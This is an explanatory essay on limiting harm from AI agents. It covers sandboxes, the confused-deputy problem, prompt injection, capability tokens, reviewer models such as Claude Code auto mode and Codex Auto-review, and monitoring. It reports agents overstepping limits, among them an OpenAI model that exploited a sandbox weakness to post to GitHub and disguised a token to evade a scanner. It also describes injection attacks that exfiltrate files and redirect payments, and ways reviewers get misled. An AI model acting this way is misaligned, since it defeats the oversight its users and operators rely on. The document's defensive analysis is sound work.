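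Limiting an agent's losses requires both a spending cap and a rate cap. If an agent can pay up to $200 at a time with no limit on the number of payments, it can still empty the account when it gets stuck in a loop. Adding a cap of three payments a day limits the loss to $600 a day. These caps protect each user better than they protect the company. If a planted line of text reaches 10,000 agents with the same caps, total losses could still reach $6 million a day.

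Delayed deletion and separate backups make mistakes reversible, though no less likely. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the deletion at PocketOS reversible. These safeguards work better for data than for messages or parcels. A mail service could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, but a message can't be taken back once somebody has read it.

### Codex's two restricted modes

OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines several of these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's two restricted modes. In read-only mode, Codex can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit anything or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, but still needs approval to write elsewhere or go online.

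The operating system applies the limits to Codex's own edits and to every program Codex starts. Otherwise, Codex could get around them by writing and running a script.

Workspace-write mode still lets an agent ruin the project it is working on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex therefore makes the folder's version history read-only, so the user can restore the last version saved there. For folders without a version history, Codex recommends read-only mode. In the cloud version, Codex removes any configured passwords and keys after project setup, before the agent starts work.

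Reading is harder to limit, because a coding agent needs to read widely. A user can set a rule on her own computer that hides particular files, such as stored passwords, from the agent. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine such file rules with network rules to give Codex only the access it needs for the current task.

The model can't lift these limits, but a user can. She can approve a single exception without reading it carefully, or switch to a full-access mode that OpenAI itself labels dangerous. Companies can block that mode. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that its administrators allow only the two restricted modes when Codex is used internally, and that staff cannot override the setting. The company's network policy lets Codex contact familiar addresses, blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

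### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within all its limits and still use its legitimate authority for the wrong party, either by mistake or because someone tricked it. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy explains the origin of the name with a story he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to update Tymshare's billing file, which customers could not touch. A customer who named the billing file as the destination could therefore destroy the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. According to UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler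 had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and the check did not distinguish between them.

Agents are especially prone to prompt injection because they constantly read text written by strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

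An agent limited to a list of permitted tools can still misuse them. One that pays bills, for example, needs the payment tool but could pay the wrong person or the wrong amount. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before carrying it out, so developers have to add that check themselves.

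In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a compromised model issued a tool call to change the account that receives a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated shop. When Mellafe Zuvic put his own program, ScopeGate, between the model and the tool, it blocked the same call because the new account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also blocks calls that use tools not listed in its policy or amounts above a set limit.

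The list of verified accounts must come from a person or system that the model cannot influence. Otherwise an attacker could get the model to add his account and then pay it. The drawback is that a user who wants to pay a new plumber has to add the plumber's account herself.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate test, it let through all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to tell how often it would wrongly block them. A check that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of letting all ten through.

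An agent with few powers can also confuse a more powerful agent into acting for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Android, where an app without permission to see the phone's location could obtain it through the settings app. The paper's remedy tracks each request's path through the whole system and applies rules to that path, instead of checking only the last agent in the chain.

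### From request to revocation

Hardy's own solution to the confused deputy problem was the capability, an unforgeable permission that identifies the specific thing it covers. Under this system, Tymshare's customers would have had to supply a capability along with the name of the debugging file, and none of them had one for the billing file.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply this idea to agents. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a bill:

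1. The model proposes a payment and declares a purpose for it from a fixed list, such as "pay bill". Software around the model passes the proposal to a policy engine, an ordinary program that applies written rules.
2. The policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be in quarantine, the requested capability must be in the catalogue, and the declared purpose must be one that the rules allow for it. The recipient must not come solely from untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. The agent's trust score must be high enough. It must already hold any permission that this one depends on, here the permission to read the balance. And the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with others that it holds. If any check fails, the agent gets a refusal with the reason.
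3. If all seven succeed, the engine signs a token that names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the purpose. Under the sample banking policy the token allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds.
4. The agent presents the token with its call to a separate gateway. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the number of calls left and whether anybody has revoked the token. It also checks that the right agent is presenting it for the right action and resource, and only then forwards the call.
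5. Each refusal or abnormal result cuts the agent's trust score by 30%. From a starting value of 0.8 it falls to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second such event the agent loses its power to change anything, and after the third the system revokes all its permissions and quarantines it.

The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, but it ties the token to one use. As described, the token doesn't record the recipient or the amount, so the design relies on the surrounding software to submit the same payment it checked. The call budget limits the number of payments but not the dollars spent, so a spending ceiling like ScopeGate's could complement it.

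An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent it started, but only for the same action and resource. The sub-agent's token can't allow more calls or expire later than the original, and each handover reduces the number of further handovers allowed.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the design on two collections of tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The last column gives the drop in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

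| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, though each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only wanted the model to write something, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used a value that the rules didn't protect, or came in through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. (Other designs rely much more heavily on tracking untrusted data.)

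The zeros probably overstate how well the design works. The researchers fixed their rules before the runs, but they had the descriptions of the test tasks when they wrote the rules, whereas a company can't know in advance what its users will ask for. The attacks also came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to get around these rules.

### Access that outlives the task

A permission can be narrow and still last too long. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies access that an agent needed for one part of a job and keeps afterwards. In the paper's example, a coding agent adding a time limit to one file finds that it must also change a second file. The paper's system, Portico, grants the agent's request for access because the written contract for the task lists that file as a possible extension, then withdraws the access when the tests pass. Portico runs those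 tests itself, because an agent that could declare its own subtask unfinished could keep its access indefinitely.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The agent finished the job in all ten runs with each version. When it later tried to read the file again, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a live model received a planted instruction to reuse its old access to change files, alter the version history or send data out. This misuse succeeded in all six cases when the model kept its access, and in none when Portico withdrew it.

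The two versions differed only in whether access was withdrawn early, so the clean split is unsurprising. It shows that ending access early did not harm these jobs, and that an agent following a planted instruction can use any leftover access. The test was not designed to measure how often this happens to agents in use.

The same problem arises with a personal agent that logs in to an airline to move a flight. If the login stays open after the airline confirms the new booking, an instruction planted in an email the following week can make the agent cancel the trip. AgentCap would end access after a set time, and Portico would end it after a specified event. A time limit is simpler, but 30 seconds may be too short for a slow website, and an hour is long enough for an attacker to do a lot of harm. Ending access when the airline confirms the change fits the task better, provided someone has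 specified what counts as a confirmation.

### Paying once after an outage

An agent can also do harm by repeating an action that was legitimate the first time. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* raises this problem in discussing a Microsoft 365 outage, not caused by an agent, that lasted about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. In the article's hypothetical example, a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent's last record of the order is still "awaiting confirmation".

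The agent's record does not show whether the order reached the supplier. If the agent orders again, the hospital may receive and pay for two shipments, but if it does nothing, the hospital may receive none. A better model would not help, because the information about whether the order arrived is in the supplier's records.

Engineers solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label that makes a repeated order count once. It works like this:

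1. Before the first attempt, the software around the model creates a label for this purchase and saves it.
2. It sends the order with the label, and the supplier's system stores the label together with the result.
3. After the outage, the software sends the same order again with the same label.
4. The supplier's system looks for the label. If it finds it, it returns the original confirmation and ships nothing new. If it doesn't, the first order never arrived, and it processes this one.

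The hospital gets one shipment in both cases. Every attempt at the same purchase has to use the same label. If the agent starts a fresh run after the outage and creates a new label, the supplier will treat the repeat as a second order. The software should therefore store the label where a new run will find it. ScopeGate rejects any call that needs a label and lacks one.

Eurasia Review adds that suppliers keep labels only for a limited time, and that an approval from before the outage may no longer be valid. The label also can't help if a nurse has meanwhile reordered by telephone, or if the supplier doesn't support labels. In those cases somebody has to compare the agent's record with the supplier's before anyone orders again.

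### Objections

Critics say nobody can write and maintain all these rules. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a logged software problem and then asks for a summary of it. The first task requires permission to write in one text box, and the second requires no write permission. Ji and colleagues define excess privilege as anything beyond the minimum set of actions that a request needs, but concede that this set is often unknown in advance.

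Having the model write the rules for each task saves labour but may block more legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested a rival system that works this way, Progent, and with GPT-4o it completed 68% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78% for their own handwritten rules. People also make mistakes when they write rules. In one of the pair's handwritten policies, no agent could ever have obtained permission to delete customer records, because two of the conditions for it contradicted each other. Software that checks the rules caught the error before anyone used the policy.

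Supporters can reply that many of the most valuable limits, such as Railway's delay on deletion, don't depend on the task, so a host can introduce them once for all its customers. It is still unclear how much work rules about particular tasks require, since Santos-Grueiro didn't measure the effort of writing Portico's contracts.

Limits also break tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. On one set of coding jobs, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 with a simple fixed list of permitted tools and files, a difference of about ten percentage points. But it strayed outside its contract in about 8% of runs with the list and never did under Portico. Preventing that is well worth the lost work if straying means deleting a database, but not if it means reading a harmless file.

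AgentCap's trust score could cause more tasks to fail. Under its formula, a single mistaken refusal lowers a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the sample policy requires 0.8 for payments. The agent would then need 79 uneventful actions before it could pay a bill again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that none of the 23 settings they tried blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

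A good limit can also let an agent do more. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, approval prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that could do little damage. Users who are interrupted less also have less reason to switch the limits off.

The code that enforces a limit can be faulty. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value computers use for impossible results, because the test for whether the amount exceeded the ceiling returned false. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws through which Claude Code ran instructions from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. Anthropic found that long-established isolation software held up well and that its own additions failed. Developers can fix such a bug permanently, which is harder to do with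 a model's tendency to make a certain mistake.

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people who should be watching it. Companies that tried Cowork complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent can do harm using only the access it has. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude then read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The network check let the files through because the address was permitted.

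Anthropic fixed the problem with a narrower limit that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now treats each address on an allowlist as permission to use everything available at that address. A similar fix would probably work for many such cases, once someone discovers them.

Narrower limits would not have helped the parent whose agent cancelled a school meeting to make room for a dentist appointment. An agent that manages a calendar must be able to move appointments, and no general rule will always protect the ones that matter most to her. The calendar could keep the old entry for her to restore, but by the time she does, the teacher may have given her slot to another family.

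## The case for a second model that checks each action

A fixed rule can recognise a command, but it can't be used to check whether the user wanted it. If a user asks her agent to clear old photos off her phone, it should delete them. Deleting them would be a serious mistake if she had asked it to sort them into albums, but a rule about which tools the agent may use treats both cases alike. The agent could ask her before each action, but if it asks dozens of times a day, she may stop reading the questions. A reviewer model can instead compare each proposed action with what she asked for.

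### What rules and prompts leave uncovered

Many programmers give Claude Code standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automated classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security rules people write in these files, and labels from human annotators suggest that the true share is much lower. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the committed files contain.

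Permission prompts would cover those cases if people read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% alone is weak evidence that prompts fail, since most commands are harmless. Users' settings files are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

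OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its restrictions off. Users like these have no check at all, so even a mediocre reviewer model would be an improvement.

The actions a reviewer is meant to stop often look like sensible problem-solving. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster. The job could have belonged to somebody else. Both agents used ordinary commands that they also needed for other work.

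### One tool call in auto mode

Claude Code's reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server that her colleagues share. The agent listed the shared branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode handles such a call like this:

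1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once, and so do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, don't count while auto mode is on. No rule allows the deletion.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Deleting branches on a server is not such an edit.
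3. The reviewer model now acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. It flags the deletion.
4. The same model gets the same text again, but this time with an instruction to reason before it answers. It checks the action against more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, then against a short list of exceptions, then against the user's request. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer. The model blocks the call.
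5. The agent receives the refusal in place of a result, with the reason and an instruction not to work around it. It can delete only the local branches, or ask her what she meant.
6. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Most calls end at the first or second step, and most of the rest pass the fast filter, so few need the slower reasoning. Companies can specify which servers and storage the reviewer treats as trusted. By default, this includes little beyond the project itself.

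The last step doesn't work when nobody is there to answer. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes a milder rule in which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results.

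An agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision through what it writes. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a server definitely belonged to her. An honest but wrong justification misleads the reviewer just as well as a deceptive one.

Text from strangers enters a run through tool results. Suppose a file in the project contains an instruction to send the user's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never receives the file, so the instruction can't influence it directly. It does receive the user's request and a command that sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the command.

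Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the text was longer and biased by the agent's account of events. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Similarly, a delete command may identify its target by a label that is defined only in a tool result. Auto mode blocks such a command by default until the agent writes out the exact location or the user names it.

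Programs that are already in the project are harder to check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it may remove a folder of leftovers or the entire source code. A reviewer that receives only the command cannot tell which. The researchers built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, in which one task was harmful and the other harmless. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block both or neither.

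Caper, which its developers compared with six existing systems, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the working environment. It then gives a reviewer model a short report of which files changed, what the command read and where it tried to connect, and keeps or undoes the changes based on the model's verdict. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, against at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the comparison is a better test of the general approach than of Anthropic's product.

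A trial run can only undo what happens inside the sealed copy, so Caper cuts off the copy's network access. If PocketOS had used Caper, the report would have contained a failed attempt to contact Railway, but nothing about what was on the disk.

Anthropic has since given its reviewer some of the missing facts in a safer way, without relying on what the agent writes. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and sends the reviewer the result. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. The reviewer now receives CLAUDE.md as well, which seems riskier, since a stranger who wrote or altered a project's files could presumably have altered that one too.

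OpenAI made the opposite choice. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for Codex usually receives relevant tool results and the updates that the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. It could in principle read the file that defines "make clean" before deciding, but an instruction planted in that file could then reach it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats how much information to give a reviewer as an open problem, because a reviewer needs context to decide well, but more text makes it slower, more expensive and easier to mislead.

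### Work handed to sub-agents

A sub-agent gets its task from another agent, which can make an unauthorised action look authorised. If a user writes "don't email anyone yet" and the main agent tells a sub-agent to email her clients, the sub-agent's record begins with that order, where a user's request would normally be. A reviewer that received only this record would treat the email as what the user wanted.

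Auto mode checks a sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts, while the user's messages are still available for comparison. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the same steps as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines all its actions and its final report, in case something the sub-agent read led it away from its task.

The check at the end is weaker than the one at the start because the sub-agent has already acted, and the main agent receives its report even if the check finds a problem. In that case, the report has a warning at the top.

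### The miss rate and the false-block rate

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for the whole process:

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | With the reasoned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by its employees: share wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions: share missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks: share missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

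The reasoned check cut wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also raised the miss rate. Some increase was bound to happen because the reasoned check examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can't catch one that the filter let through. Of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the filter missed 18 and the reasoned check released another 39.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because its agents really made these mistakes. It is also the least certain figure, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any mistake that nobody noticed. Anthropic also adjusted the fast filter using its set of overeager actions, so the results may be slightly better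 than they would be on new actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work. The reviewer accepted the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as covering a similar action later. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix so far had done more harm than good.

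Under Anthropic's current rules for consent, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and a specific approval normally covers one action. These rules directly address the March failures, but the documentation gives no new miss rate for overeager actions, so it's hard to say how much they have helped.

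Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, mostly by giving it more facts about the environment it protects. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, auto mode then caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld set is good evidence of progress, because Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to it. But the 7% can't replace the 17%, which was measured on real mistakes by agents rather than synthetic attacks.

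Auto mode misses one dangerous action in six. Anthropic argues that this is a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic later reported that paid testers had missed far more dangerous commands than auto mode did.

### Review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent takes over the approvals that the first agent needs before acting outside its sandbox.

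Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody 720 times, so auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240, in line with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200.

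The reviewer approved 99% of the requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks such requests, but not that its decisions are right, since people approve nearly everything and a reviewer that approved everything would score higher.

OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous cases to show what Auto-review misses, so OpenAI created some. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Among actions prompted by planted instructions, it refused 99.3% of those that involved running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, it refused 90.2%. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. In a separate test of whole runs, Auto-review caught 96.1%, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any action in it, even one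 that came after the damage.

These results don't show which company has the better reviewer, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real mistakes and OpenAI's 10% from invented ones, and the two reviewers examine different actions. An agent that ruins files inside its sandbox never triggers Auto-review, so OpenAI's approach depends on setting the sandbox's boundary well. Auto mode also lets ordinary edits inside a project through, but it reviews many shell commands there.

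Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, with the user's approval included in its input, and may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users on Team plans had to switch on. From 14 August 2026, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but manual approval was still the default for scripts and for organisations with special settings for health data.

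In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but its published data covers only Claude Code. A reviewer that is good at recognising a dangerous deletion in a software project may be worse at judging whether a user wanted a particular email sent to her landlord.

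Some experienced users already treat messages differently from other actions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's business customers for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's work.

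Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The reviewer may be useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of safe calls, a session of 26 safe calls has about a 10% chance of including a block.

### Shared blind spots

The agent and its reviewer usually come from the same company and may have learned the same bad habits. Claude Code's default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, and when that is unavailable, the model running the session often takes over. If the agent assumes a disk is only for testing, its reviewer might then be inclined to assume the same.

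There is little direct evidence on this. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews written by Claude models, lists as a limitation that language models can favour outputs like their own, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer excuses an agent's mistake. The March misses are more suggestive, because the reviewer usually failed by reading too much into a vague request, as an overeager agent does. Vague requests are hard for anyone, though, so this doesn't prove that the two models share a flaw.

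Defenders of reviewer models can reply that a separate check helps even when the reviewer and the agent are the same model. The agent has a task to finish, so it treats a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action may run. In auto mode, the reviewer also judges the action without the agent's justifications. A miss rate measured on real mistakes by a company's own agents already includes the effect of shared blind spots, while one measured on invented attacks may not. This could partly explain why auto mode did worse on the 52 real actions than on the synthetic leaks.

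### Errors that reach everyone

Users who approve actions themselves make different mistakes at different times. But a single reviewer model that serves every user and wrongly accepts a certain kind of deletion will tend to accept it wherever it comes up.

An outage is a milder form of this problem because Claude Code refuses any action for which Anthropic's server returns no verdict. A server failure could therefore stall a great many agents, but it wouldn't let unreviewed commands through. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off remotely, after which new sessions start with manual approval.

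A reviewer that runs but gives the wrong answer is worse than one that stops working, because nobody gets an error message. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The company is fixing these weaknesses, but it doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

The best protection is to keep some decisions away from the reviewer. A user can write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the reviewer checks the action. Nuro's engineers use deny rules for commands that delete a folder and everything inside it. Anthropic also has what it calls hard denies, which the reviewer must enforce even if the user asks for the action. One example is sending secrets to an outside address. Hard denies are less firm than deny rules because the reviewer still has to recognise that an action is forbidden.

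Instructions in the conversation are even less firm. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send its changes to the shared server, the reviewer will block any attempt, but it has to find that message each time it checks an action. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message but wouldn't remove a deny rule.

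## The case for watching all use and repairing quickly

Approval prompts, fixed limits and reviewer models all depend on someone deciding in advance what counts as dangerous. OpenAI chose which actions a dot must ask about, and Anthropic wrote auto mode's list of forbidden actions. People who favour monitoring expect such lists to stay incomplete. They want the company to watch what its agents do for all users and fix each new kind of failure before many people encounter it.

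### What tests before release leave out

A company might test a new version of its agent on 10,000 tasks. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in the test. A test ten times as large would still miss it more than a third of the time. Once users give the agent 100 million tasks a day, the same failure happens about 1,000 times daily.

Tests also cover only the tasks that testers can think of. Users may connect mailboxes with fifteen years of clutter, ask for things nobody at the company imagined, or send the agent to websites that changed the night before.

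OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company's staff used internally for very long tasks. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it for using an access token, so it disguised the token and carried on.

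OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run, whereas a reviewer model judges one action at a time. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more. OpenAI gave no counts, but it rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient, because one of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

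This is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests don't, though it comes from a small group of closely monitored employees. The other half of the argument is that one repair can protect everybody. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by software, it protected customers who had never heard of PocketOS and would never have changed their own settings.

### From a trace to a repair

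Take an invented fault. A pet shop starts ticking a "deliver monthly" box by default, and a shopping agent whose user asked for one bag of dog food buys a subscription. None of the company's tests included such a box. The company could find and repair the fault like this:

1. It records a trace of every run. OpenAI's logs for Codex, for example, can include the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network requests that Codex allowed or blocked. An ordinary security log would show only that an order went out. The trace also shows that the user wanted one bag.
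2. It counts errors, retries, complaints and actions that users undo. Here nothing produced an error, because the order went through, but cancellations at this shop jump.
3. It has a model grade a sample of traces, since many users won't notice a subscription until the second bag arrives. The grader judges whether the agent did what the user asked.
4. It groups similar failures. Software turns a short description of each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and puts descriptions with similar numbers together. Reports about dog food, vitamins and razor blades end up in one group, in which users asked for one purchase and got a subscription.
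5. It ranks the groups by how much harm they do, how many people they affect and whether those people can undo it. An unwanted $30 subscription ranks below three cases in which an agent sent medical records to the wrong address.
6. It passes the worst groups to people. An engineer reads a few traces and finds the ticked box. OpenAI does something similar with security alerts about Codex. An AI triage agent examines the logs and gives its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation.
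7. It stops the harm, fixes the cause and adds a ticked box to the tests that the next version has to pass.

The grader in the third step must be able to report that nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to criticise every conversation will find some fault, however small. A company using such a grader would conclude that its agent fails all the time.

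TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026) divides much of the same work into logging, watching for known signals, and searching for failures that nobody has thought of. Clark runs Distributional, which sells tools for this work and sponsored the episode, so he has a commercial interest in promoting such searches. But one of his examples, "lazy" hallucinations in tool use, supports the need for them. The term presumably means that an agent makes up a tool's result instead of calling the tool. Such a run contains no errors or retries, so counting those wouldn't find it.

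### Ways to stop the harm

A rollback returns users to the previous version of the agent. It works when the new version introduced the fault, but it would not help with the dog food, because that problem came from a change in the shop rather than in the agent. A rollback also brings back any faults the new version had fixed.

The company has to be able to roll back more than the model. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) argues that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, rather than code changes submitted for review. For an agent, configuration includes the developer's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Rewording a sentence in either can change what millions of agents do, so it calls for the same caution as releasing a new model.

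Disabling a tool is a narrower measure. For example, the company can switch off payments, at one shop or everywhere, while agents continue to compare prices. Engineers often build such a switch (a feature flag) in advance so they can use it without releasing a new version.

Revoking credentials is better when an attacker may be steering the agent, because the mail service or bank will refuse all of the agent's requests. This is practical for a whole fleet only if the agents have their own tokens instead of their users' passwords.

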